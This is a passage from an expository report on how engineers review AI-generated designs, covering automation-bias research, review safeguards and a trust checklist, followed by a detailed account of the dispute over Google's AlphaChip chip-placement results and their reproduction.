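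PEGNL also accepts that full verification may be impractical for tools whose internal logic nobody can inspect, including most language models. It expects more human review to make up for this, so the protection depends heavily on how well people review AI output.

### How people review AI output

Long before language models, psychologists studied this problem as *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking it properly. People may miss a fault because the machine didn't flag it, or act on its wrong advice. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which Tan summarises, found that experts and beginners are both susceptible and that training alone doesn't prevent these errors. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues reported that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI recommendation whether or not it was correct. A fluent analysis report attached to the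 bracket could have the same effect.

Newer evidence is less one-sided. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with help from AI. When a team was right at first, bad advice misled it only 1.7% of the time. Teams missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from correct advice, so on these measures they were slightly too cautious.

But when AI systems agreed on a wrong answer, more than 10% of the time they misled teams that had been right. When one AI system agreed with a team's own wrong answer, the team failed to adopt correct advice 64.5% of the time. This matters for engineering reviews because, as discussed earlier, AI models often make the same mistakes. An engineer who sees that three models approved the bracket may give their agreement too much weight.

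Most of this research doesn't involve engineers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) found that 20 of the 22 studies it examined used lay people or crowd workers. The experiment in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. In late 2025, 447 software engineers at Microsoft each reviewed the same four pieces of code, three of which contained deliberate bugs. The researchers randomly labelled each author as junior or senior, and as having used AI or not.

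The AI label had no detectable effect on the ratings, but the seniority label had a small one. Engineers rated identical code about 0.15 standard deviations higher when it seemed to come from a senior author, and they also thought it was more secure. The seniority label didn't change how many comments they left.

The study may have found no AI effect because almost all the participants (97.8%) used AI to write code themselves. An earlier study at a Chinese technology company found that the penalty for AI use came almost entirely from reviewers who hadn't adopted it. Some participants may also have overlooked the label. The result suggests that these engineers weren't prejudiced against AI-assisted work, but it is no evidence that they examined it more closely.

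Butler and colleagues measured reviewers' ratings and comments, but not how many of the deliberate bugs they found. Some participants left no comments even on code with these bugs, so partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one comment.

*Transformer-Based Interfaces for Mechanical Assembly Design* (2025) tested an AI assistant for designing gear trains. One participant who knew little about gears decided to trust the AI and take its top suggestion. An experienced gear designer also chose the top suggestion, and when the assistant rated every option equally, this designer became frustrated and didn't fall back on intuition. One expert's behaviour can't show how common such reliance is, but it fits the older finding that expertise doesn't prevent automation bias.

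### Making a review more informative

One remedy is to have the engineer reach a verdict before seeing the AI's. For the bracket, the engineer would list the likely failures and estimate the buckling load by hand before opening the generated report. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent human and AI judgements improves accuracy. Tan's framework allows a company to require this early verdict but doesn't depend on it. The company could also hide the designer's name and title, which would remove the cue that influenced the Microsoft engineers.

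First verdicts also let a company measure how people respond to advice. *Beyond AI advice* looks at cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed, and calculates separately how often people accepted correct and incorrect advice. Suppose an engineer and an AI reviewer disagree about 40 brackets, with these invented results:

| Who was right at first | Cases | Engineer switched to the AI's verdict | Engineer right in the end |
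|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| The engineer | 15 | 9 | 6 |

The advice helped overall, since the engineer was right about 15 of these brackets before seeing it and 26 afterwards. But the engineer also abandoned nine correct verdicts. If some of those nine brackets were dangerous, the overall improvement might not be worth it.

Planted errors would measure what share of bad designs the reviewer stops. The company could add 20 bracket designs with known faults to the normal queue. If the reviewer found 14, the estimated catch rate would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 88%. Adding sound designs would show how often the reviewer rejects good ones. The planted faults need to resemble the generator's real mistakes, because a missing bolt hole is much easier to spot than a load case that omits vibration. Someone must also remove the faulty files before they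 reach the factory.

A limit on review load is easier to enforce. If a proper review takes two hours, one engineer can do at most 20 in a 40-hour week. An engineer who signs 60 has spent no more than 40 minutes on each on average, and the company can see this from its own records. The limit helps only if the remaining designs wait for review or a quicker check rules them out, and not if a manager approves them unread.

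A signature is easier to interpret when the engineer must also record the reasons for it. If the engineer writes "I calculated the buckling load by hand and got 3.6 times the rated load; I did not check fatigue" instead of just "Approved", the next reader can see what the engineer relied on and what still needs checking. An AI system could write that sentence too, so a colleague should sometimes ask the engineer to explain the calculation in person.

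There is little direct evidence that these measures help engineers find more faults in AI-generated designs. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* calls for controlled studies of automation bias and fatigue among reviewers of AI-written code. It also lists written reasons and validation logs among the evidence whose effect on reviews still needs testing. Until those studies exist, a company would do better to measure how well its own reviewers find faults than to assume that a new form has made them more careful.

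### The trust checklist

Architecture 2.0 provides a checklist of nine questions for deciding whether a result deserves the level of belief it asks for. Here they are, slightly reworded and applied to the tooling order, using the ledger entry from earlier and the successful bench test:

| Question | Answer for the bracket | Enough to order tooling? |
|---|---|---|
| What output is the company trusting? | One CAD file from a known generator version | Yes, if the factory gets the same file |
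| What is the claim? | 30% less mass, with no yielding or buckling under a steady 1,200 newtons | No, it leaves out fatigue |
| What could the generator see and change? | The prompt is on file, but there is no list of permitted changes | No |
| What feedback supports the claim? | Solver results for 412 candidates, including failures, and one bench test | No, one bracket can't show how much others vary |
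| At what fidelity? | Simulation and a physical test, both under a steady load | No, the real machine vibrates |
| Where did the result come from? | Solver version, settings and seed are on record; the strength data are for rolled plate | No, the bracket is printed |
| What must stay private, and who can audit it? | The customer's vibration readings; no auditor yet | No |
| What can reject the design? | The stress and buckling limits and the bench test | No, none of them covers fatigue |
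| Who commits? | The lead mechanical engineer | Yes |

By signing, the engineer answers only the last of the eight questions. The engineer could still help answer several of the others by approving a few more brackets for vibration testing.

A weakness of the checklist is that two of its answers can depend on one person's opinion. Expert review is one of the things that can reject a design, so a company could name its lead engineer there and again under "Who commits?" The book's separate ownership test covers who defined the aim, accepted the simplifications, trusted the evidence, had the power to reject the result, and made the final commitment. A company could name the same person for all five. For an expensive order, the person who can reject the design should not be the person who wants it to go ahead.

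### When a person should decide

Brian Neff of Liquid Instruments told EEWorld that AI should never have final authority over requirements, validation criteria, acceptance decisions or risk assessments. Neff accepts that this may change, but has seen nothing yet to justify changing it.

Architecture 2.0 reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that people judge designs better than AI does. It acknowledges that human judgement can be biased, inconsistent and incomplete. It argues that design decisions have economic, ethical and organisational consequences that a model can't be held accountable for. People also know things that nobody has written down. In one of the book's examples, a packaging engineer knows that dividing a chip in a certain way will disrupt its power supply. The mechanic who knows that the bracket sits beside a vibrating motor has the same kind of knowledge.

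These are good reasons for a named person to decide whether to order the tooling, but they don't mean a person should inspect every hole. A person who repeated the wing-spar gate's 23 checks on each of 1,000 parts with 99.9% accuracy would get about 23 of the 23,000 checks wrong. A sound automatic checker would have no false acceptances. Tan calls human review of every AI contribution a conservative response, but points out that such review alone doesn't record what anyone checked or against which specification.

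Routine review can also be a poor way to find faults in the specification. Suppose a checker correctly finds that 1,000 brackets meet the specification, but mechanics can't fit 20 of them because the clearance rule leaves too little room for a spanner. At two hours each, reviewing all the brackets would take 2,000 hours, or 200 hours for each faulty bracket found if reviewers caught half of the 20. A mechanic who spent an afternoon trying the rule on a real machine might expose the problem in all 20.

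The named person should still be able to stop a design that has passed every automatic check, because the specification may have omitted something. Overruling a rejection is riskier because, even if the engineer is right, the checker's guarantee no longer covers that design. The company should record any such decision as human judgement and have someone else review the reasons before the design goes ahead.

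## When experts disagree about the evidence: AI chip placement

Even a well-run review can stall if specialists disagree about whether a design method works. Probably the longest public dispute of this kind over AI concerns a Google system that arranges components on computer chips. Google researchers first described it in 2020. Since then, two groups have challenged their results, a journal has investigated, and researchers have answered some of the questions with new experiments.

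### How the system arranges a chip

Google Research's *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that a chip contains dozens of blocks, such as memory or control. A block has *macros*, large components, mostly memory, and much smaller *standard cells*, which perform simple logic. *Macro placement* means deciding where the macros go. A poor arrangement needs longer wires, which can waste power and delay signals, but engineers can't measure the effect accurately until software has placed the cells and routed the wires.

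Google's system, which the company named AlphaChip in 2024, uses reinforcement learning: it tries many layouts and adjusts its choices to earn a higher score. It divides the block into a grid and places the macros one at a time. A simpler program then arranges clusters of standard cells around them and calculates a proxy cost. With the weights used in later tests, this is

proxy cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion.

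For one layout of Ariane, an open-source processor, the cost (lower is better) was 0.102 + 0.5 × 0.518 + 0.5 × 0.973 = 0.848.

The program estimates wirelength by adding the width and height of the smallest rectangle that contains all the points a wire must connect. For points at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 4), the estimate is 3 + 4 = 7. The density term penalises crowding, and the congestion term penalises places where too many wires would have to pass. The formula does not measure *timing*, which is whether signals arrive at the right time for the chip to work.

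The system can also train on other blocks before it starts on a new one. This *pre-training* became one of the main points of disagreement.

### The 2021 claim and the first challenges

*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie et al., *Nature*, 2021) reported that its system took less than six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat those of human designers on power, performance and area. It also reported better results than two established methods, simulated annealing and RePlAce. Simulated annealing repeatedly moves and swaps macros, sometimes accepting a worse layout to escape a dead end. RePlAce is university software that treats components as electric charges that repel one another.

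The main results covered five blocks from Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), its chips for running AI. The six hours excluded 48 hours of pre-training on 20 other blocks. According to slides by Goldie and Mirhoseini, human experts took six to eight weeks on one TPU block and used 57.07 metres of wire, while the system took 24 hours and used 55.42 metres, 2.9% less. If the experts spent all those weeks on placement, the saving in time looks much more important than the saving in wire.

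Google released code in January 2022, but not the TPU blocks, the code for its simulated annealing comparison, or readable source code for two important parts of the method. A second group at Google had written an internal study, "Stronger Baselines", which tested the method on 17 public circuits and 20 TPU blocks and found that a better version of simulated annealing usually beat the method. Google declined to approve the study for publication. According to the *Nature* authors, a Google committee found that the study's experiments didn't support its conclusions.

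For *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the parts missing from Google's released code and ran it on modern public circuits. Simulated annealing and commercial software from Cadence both produced better layouts overall. *Updates Spark Uproar*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that Google's code took 32.31 hours, simulated annealing 12.5 hours, and Cadence's tool three minutes.

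Igor Markov, a specialist in chip placement, combined the two critical studies in a preprint, *The False Dawn* (2023), and then in a journal article, *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024). He concluded that the *Nature* paper had not improved on existing methods and that readers could have no confidence in its main claims.

Markov also reported fraud allegations from a former Google engineer, who sued the company after being fired. The *Nature* authors deny any misconduct and cite a Google investigator's sworn statement that the engineer admitted having no evidence of fraud. The technical tests can't settle whether there was fraud, because a weak comparison may be an honest mistake.

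### *Nature*'s addendum and the authors' reply

*Nature* added a warning to the paper in September 2023 and began a second round of peer review. A year later, it removed the warning and published an addendum by the authors, who also released a version of AlphaChip they had pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, quote a *Nature* editor as saying there was "little that actually needs correcting". Markov replied that the addendum addressed none of the major concerns.

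Goldie and colleagues objected mainly that the San Diego team had not tested the published method. They said the team had skipped pre-training, used much less computing power, stopped training too early and chosen circuits for old manufacturing processes. Engineers name these processes in nanometres (nm), and smaller numbers generally mean newer technology.

Pre-training can help. In the *Nature* experiments on Ariane, a system without it needed 48 hours to approach the results that the pre-trained system achieved in six. But the San Diego team had followed the instructions available at the time, and Google had written in them that training from scratch gave comparable or better results. Google had also not yet released a pre-trained model.

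The team then repeated the work with most of these objections in mind and reported the results in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025). A peer-reviewed journal accepted the paper in December 2025.

| | *Nature* paper | First San Diego test | Updated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 20 TPU blocks | None | Google's released model, pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks |
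| Programs collecting experience | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| Graphics processors | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Training rounds on the public circuits | Not comparable | 200 | Up to 400 |
| Manufacturing process | Below 7 nm, according to Goldie and colleagues | 45 and 12 nm | 45, 12 and 7 nm |

The updated test still used fewer processors than the *Nature* paper. Cheng's San Diego team justifies this by citing a follow-up paper in which Google researchers recommended a setup with eight graphics processors and found that extra collecting programs mainly save time. The team also checked its setup on Google's public version of Ariane, where it reached a proxy cost of 0.761 with the pre-trained model, compared with Google's published 0.787. This is good evidence that the team was running the released code properly.

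### What the updated test found

The team compared the methods on three processor designs, each in three manufacturing processes. These are the results for BlackParrot, a design with 220 macros, at 7 nm. The timing column adds up how late signals arrive across the chip, so lower is better.

| Method | Wire | Total lateness | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip from scratch | 11.4 m | 2,044 ns | 56 hours |
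| AlphaChip with pre-training | 8.9 m | 1,449 ns | 58 hours |
| Simulated annealing | 7.3 m | 425 ns | 10 hours |
| RePlAce | 6.7 m | 590 ns | 12 minutes |
| Cadence tool | 6.1 m | 240 ns | 39 minutes |
| Human expert | 6.5 m | 357 ns | Under 12 hours |

Goldie and colleagues were right that pre-training mattered here, since it reduced wire length by 22%. But the pre-trained system still performed worse than every alternative.

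The full results are closer than this example suggests. Simulated annealing used less wire than pre-trained AlphaChip in seven of nine cases. Cheng and colleagues write that AlphaChip had better total timing in six of nine, but their results table supports at most five, so the two methods were roughly level on timing. Human experts did better than AlphaChip in five of six cases on the two larger designs, and the Cadence tool used the least wire in eight of nine cases.

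AlphaChip also needed far more computing. For BlackParrot at 45 nm, it used about 21,500 processor-hours, compared with about 900 for simulated annealing and fewer than three for Cadence's tool. These figures count each graphics processor as ten ordinary ones.

Goldie and colleagues had objected to comparisons with newer commercial software because it might have borrowed from their work. Cheng and colleagues therefore ran a 2019 version of the Cadence tool on Ariane at 7 nm. The tool's layout used 13% less wire than pre-trained AlphaChip's, but its total timing was somewhat worse. This suggests that a competitive commercial tool existed before Google described its method.

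AlphaChip's results also varied from run to run. Three runs on Ariane with the same random seed gave total lateness of 164, 228 and 355 ns. On another version of the circuit, one training run succeeded and an identical one failed. A timing result based on one layout per block could therefore depend a good deal on luck.

One of the team's earlier criticisms did not hold up. Google's method used a rough initial layout from commercial software to group the standard cells, a step that the *Nature* paper had not disclosed. In 2023, the San Diego team found that using this layout could improve wirelength by up to 10%. Goldie and colleagues replied that removing it made almost no difference on one TPU block, and a reader of Communications of the ACM objected that one sparsely filled block proved little. When the San Diego team repeated its test with the newer code at 7 nm, the advantage disappeared.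 The omission was still a gap in the paper's description of the method, but the undisclosed step no longer appears to explain the results.

The updated study tests the method as published in 2021, which may not be the best AlphaChip can do now. In *Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Jiang, Songhori and colleagues had already switched to DREAMPlace, a better program for arranging standard cells, which Goldie and colleagues now recommend. Cheng and colleagues left this version out of the main comparison because they wanted to evaluate the original claim. They later tried it on three circuits and posted the results separately.

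### Does a good proxy cost mean a good chip?

In the BlackParrot example at 7 nm, the human expert's layout used 27% less wire than pre-trained AlphaChip's and had only a quarter of the total lateness. But the expert's layout had a much worse proxy cost, 1.186 compared with 0.908, so a system rewarded for a low proxy cost would have selected AlphaChip's layout even though it made a worse chip.

To see how common this is, Cheng and colleagues took 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane at 7 nm and compared their proxy costs with their final results. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The correlation was 0.40 for wirelength, 0.32 for power and 0.09 for total timing. Of any two of these layouts, the one with the better proxy cost would therefore have less wire about 70% of the time but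 better timing only about 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

Goldie and colleagues had criticised an earlier version of this test for including only layouts with low proxy costs, all from one 45 nm circuit. The updated version also covers a single circuit and leaves out the worst layouts. This omission probably lowers the correlation, since the proxy may be good at telling terrible layouts from decent ones. But near the end of a search, the system chooses among decent layouts, where the correlation is weak. Goldie and colleagues also argue, correctly, that machine learning often succeeds with imperfect proxies, but whether it succeeded here depends on the final chip results.

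In *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2024) introduced ChiPBench, a benchmark based on those final results. It has 20 public circuits, eight of which contain macros. Each method arranges the components, then the same open-source software, OpenROAD, completes the design and measures its power, timing and area. Everything is public, so anyone can repeat the process.

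Wang and colleagues tested six methods against OpenROAD's placer. In this table of their macro-placement results, lower scores are better and OpenROAD scores 1.00 in every column. The first column is an estimate of wirelength based only on the macros. Many researchers optimise this estimate because it is available immediately.

| Method | Macro wirelength estimate | Final wirelength | Total lateness |
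|---|---|---|---|
| WireMask-EA | 0.65 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| ChiPFormer | 0.68 | 1.02 | 1.36 |
| AutoDMP | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.54 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.84 | 1.10 | 1.31 |
| DREAMPlace | 0.86 | 1.06 | 1.03 |
| MaskPlace | 1.68 | 1.15 | 0.98 |

MaskPlace had by far the worst estimate and the best timing of the six methods. AutoDMP was the only one that reduced the final wirelength, but its timing was the worst. A chip with little total wire can still be slow, because a few critical signals may have to travel a long way.

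Wang and colleagues found that the macro estimate correlated only weakly with any final result. An estimate that included all the components predicted final wirelength very well, but wirelength predicted timing poorly. The benchmark did not include Google's AlphaChip or its proxy cost, which also accounts for density and congestion. The results therefore support the general concern about proxies but do not show how AlphaChip would have scored.

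Researchers are still working on the problem. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) points out that power delivery and the space around macros also affect quality, and favours learning the reward from experts' layouts.

### Which disagreements the evidence settled

| Kind of disagreement | Question | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Did the *Nature* paper compare the system with strong enough alternatives? | Mostly settled on public circuits, where stronger alternatives usually match or beat it |
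| Proxy | Does a low proxy cost predict a good chip? | Partly for wire and power; hardly at all for timing, on the circuit tested |
| Missing code or data | Can outsiders repeat the work? | They can run the released system, but not the original experiments |
| Confidential designs | Did the system beat the alternatives on Google's own blocks? | Unsettled |
| Independence | Can readers rely on tests by people with a stake in the result? | Partly settled, because others have repeated some of the San Diego results |

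Tests with more computing power or better public circuits could still change the first two answers, but they can't settle the question about Google's own blocks. AlphaChip could be excellent on TPU blocks, which may resemble those it was trained on, and mediocre on unfamiliar processors. The *Nature* and San Diego results would then both be correct, but the system would be much less general than many readers thought.

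The released model also doesn't fully resolve the question about missing data. Google has not published the blocks it used for pre-training, and Markov points out that outsiders therefore can't check whether a test circuit was among them. The San Diego team's attempts to pre-train their own models failed on some larger or more varied sets of circuits. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction of the *Nature* claims by an outside group.

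Almost everyone involved has a stake. The *Nature* authors were evaluating their own invention. Cheng and Kahng helped create RePlAce, one of the methods that invention was reported to beat. Goldie and colleagues say that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and that he did not disclose in his article that he had co-written the internal Google study it relied on. If so, Markov's article combined two sources of evidence but was not an independent judgement of them.

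These connections are reasons to check the work, but they don't make it wrong. The San Diego team published their scripts and circuits, and a journal reviewer and other researchers reproduced their simulated annealing results, so a reader can put some trust in those results without trusting the team. To accept Google's results on TPU blocks, a reader has to trust Google.

### What production use shows

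Goldie and colleagues report that the chips Google sent for manufacture included 10 AlphaChip layouts in TPU v5e, 15 in v5p and 25 in Trillium, the next generation. Google also used seven in its Axion processor. This shows that the layouts were good enough to manufacture and that Google's chip engineers kept choosing them.

The published evidence doesn't show how the same chips would have turned out with another method. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that, in each TPU generation, AlphaChip's layouts reduced wirelength on average compared with layouts by Google's own engineers. But wirelength is a poor guide to timing, and the engineers' layouts may not have been the best available alternative. Google has not published final power and timing for the same production blocks with and without AlphaChip.

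Markov suggests that Google may have been "dogfooding", or using its own product even though it was inferior, perhaps on blocks that don't limit the chip's speed. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd, because TPUs are a multi-billion-dollar project and the chip team took a long time to trust the system. Their argument is somewhat persuasive, because engineers responsible for an expensive chip have good reason to reject bad layouts. The growing number of layouts is also easier to explain if the system was useful. But it could have been useful for saving engineers' time even if a commercial tool would have produced equally good layouts.

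The closest thing to a direct comparison is a blind study Google ran in May 2020. For each of 20 TPU blocks, the responsible engineer ranked anonymous layouts by final quality, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool 13 to 4 with three ties, and another 15 to 1 with four ties. If the methods were equally good, splits at least this uneven would occur by chance about 5% of the time for the first tool and less than 0.1% of the time for the second.

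This was a sensible design, and it is the best evidence in AlphaChip's favour. But outsiders can't check the result, because Goldie and colleagues did not name the tools or publish the scores, saying that licence terms prohibit public comparisons. Outsiders also can't check the opposite claim, made in a lawsuit that Markov cites, that Google had obtained better results with commercial tools before submitting the *Nature* paper.

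### The record that would have helped in 2021

Architecture 2.0 reviews the public record of the case using its own list of 12 items. The 2021 paper clearly described the aim, the task, how the system represented a chip, and what role AI played, and these drew little argument. Most of the argument was about what the paper lacked: a setup others could run, a computing budget they could match, a list of failed runs, a test both sides accepted, and a statement of what would overturn the claim.

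This diagnosis is useful, but it is weak evidence for the list because the AlphaChip dispute helped motivate the book. Janapa Reddi also acknowledges that a complete record would not have settled who was right.

Still, a fairly short record could have prevented several years of argument. It would have included final power and timing for Ariane, a design that was already public, from several runs with different seeds. It would also have included the code and settings for every baseline, with simulated annealing given as much computing as AlphaChip, and a statement of whether the claim depended on pre-training and how much computing that took. Critics could then have tested the right version in 2021 instead of waiting until 2024 for a pre-trained model.

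Google could have published the number and sizes of the macros in its confidential TPU blocks, and how full each block was. An outside auditor acceptable to both Google and its critics could have repeated the blind study under a confidentiality agreement, with commercial vendors choosing the settings for their own tools. The auditor might still have had to keep the vendors' names secret under licence terms, but could have published the number of wins and losses.

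The record should also have included a sentence such as "We will withdraw the claim of superiority if simulated annealing, given equal computing time, produces better final power and timing on most of these blocks." Both sides could have argued about that sentence before anyone knew the results.
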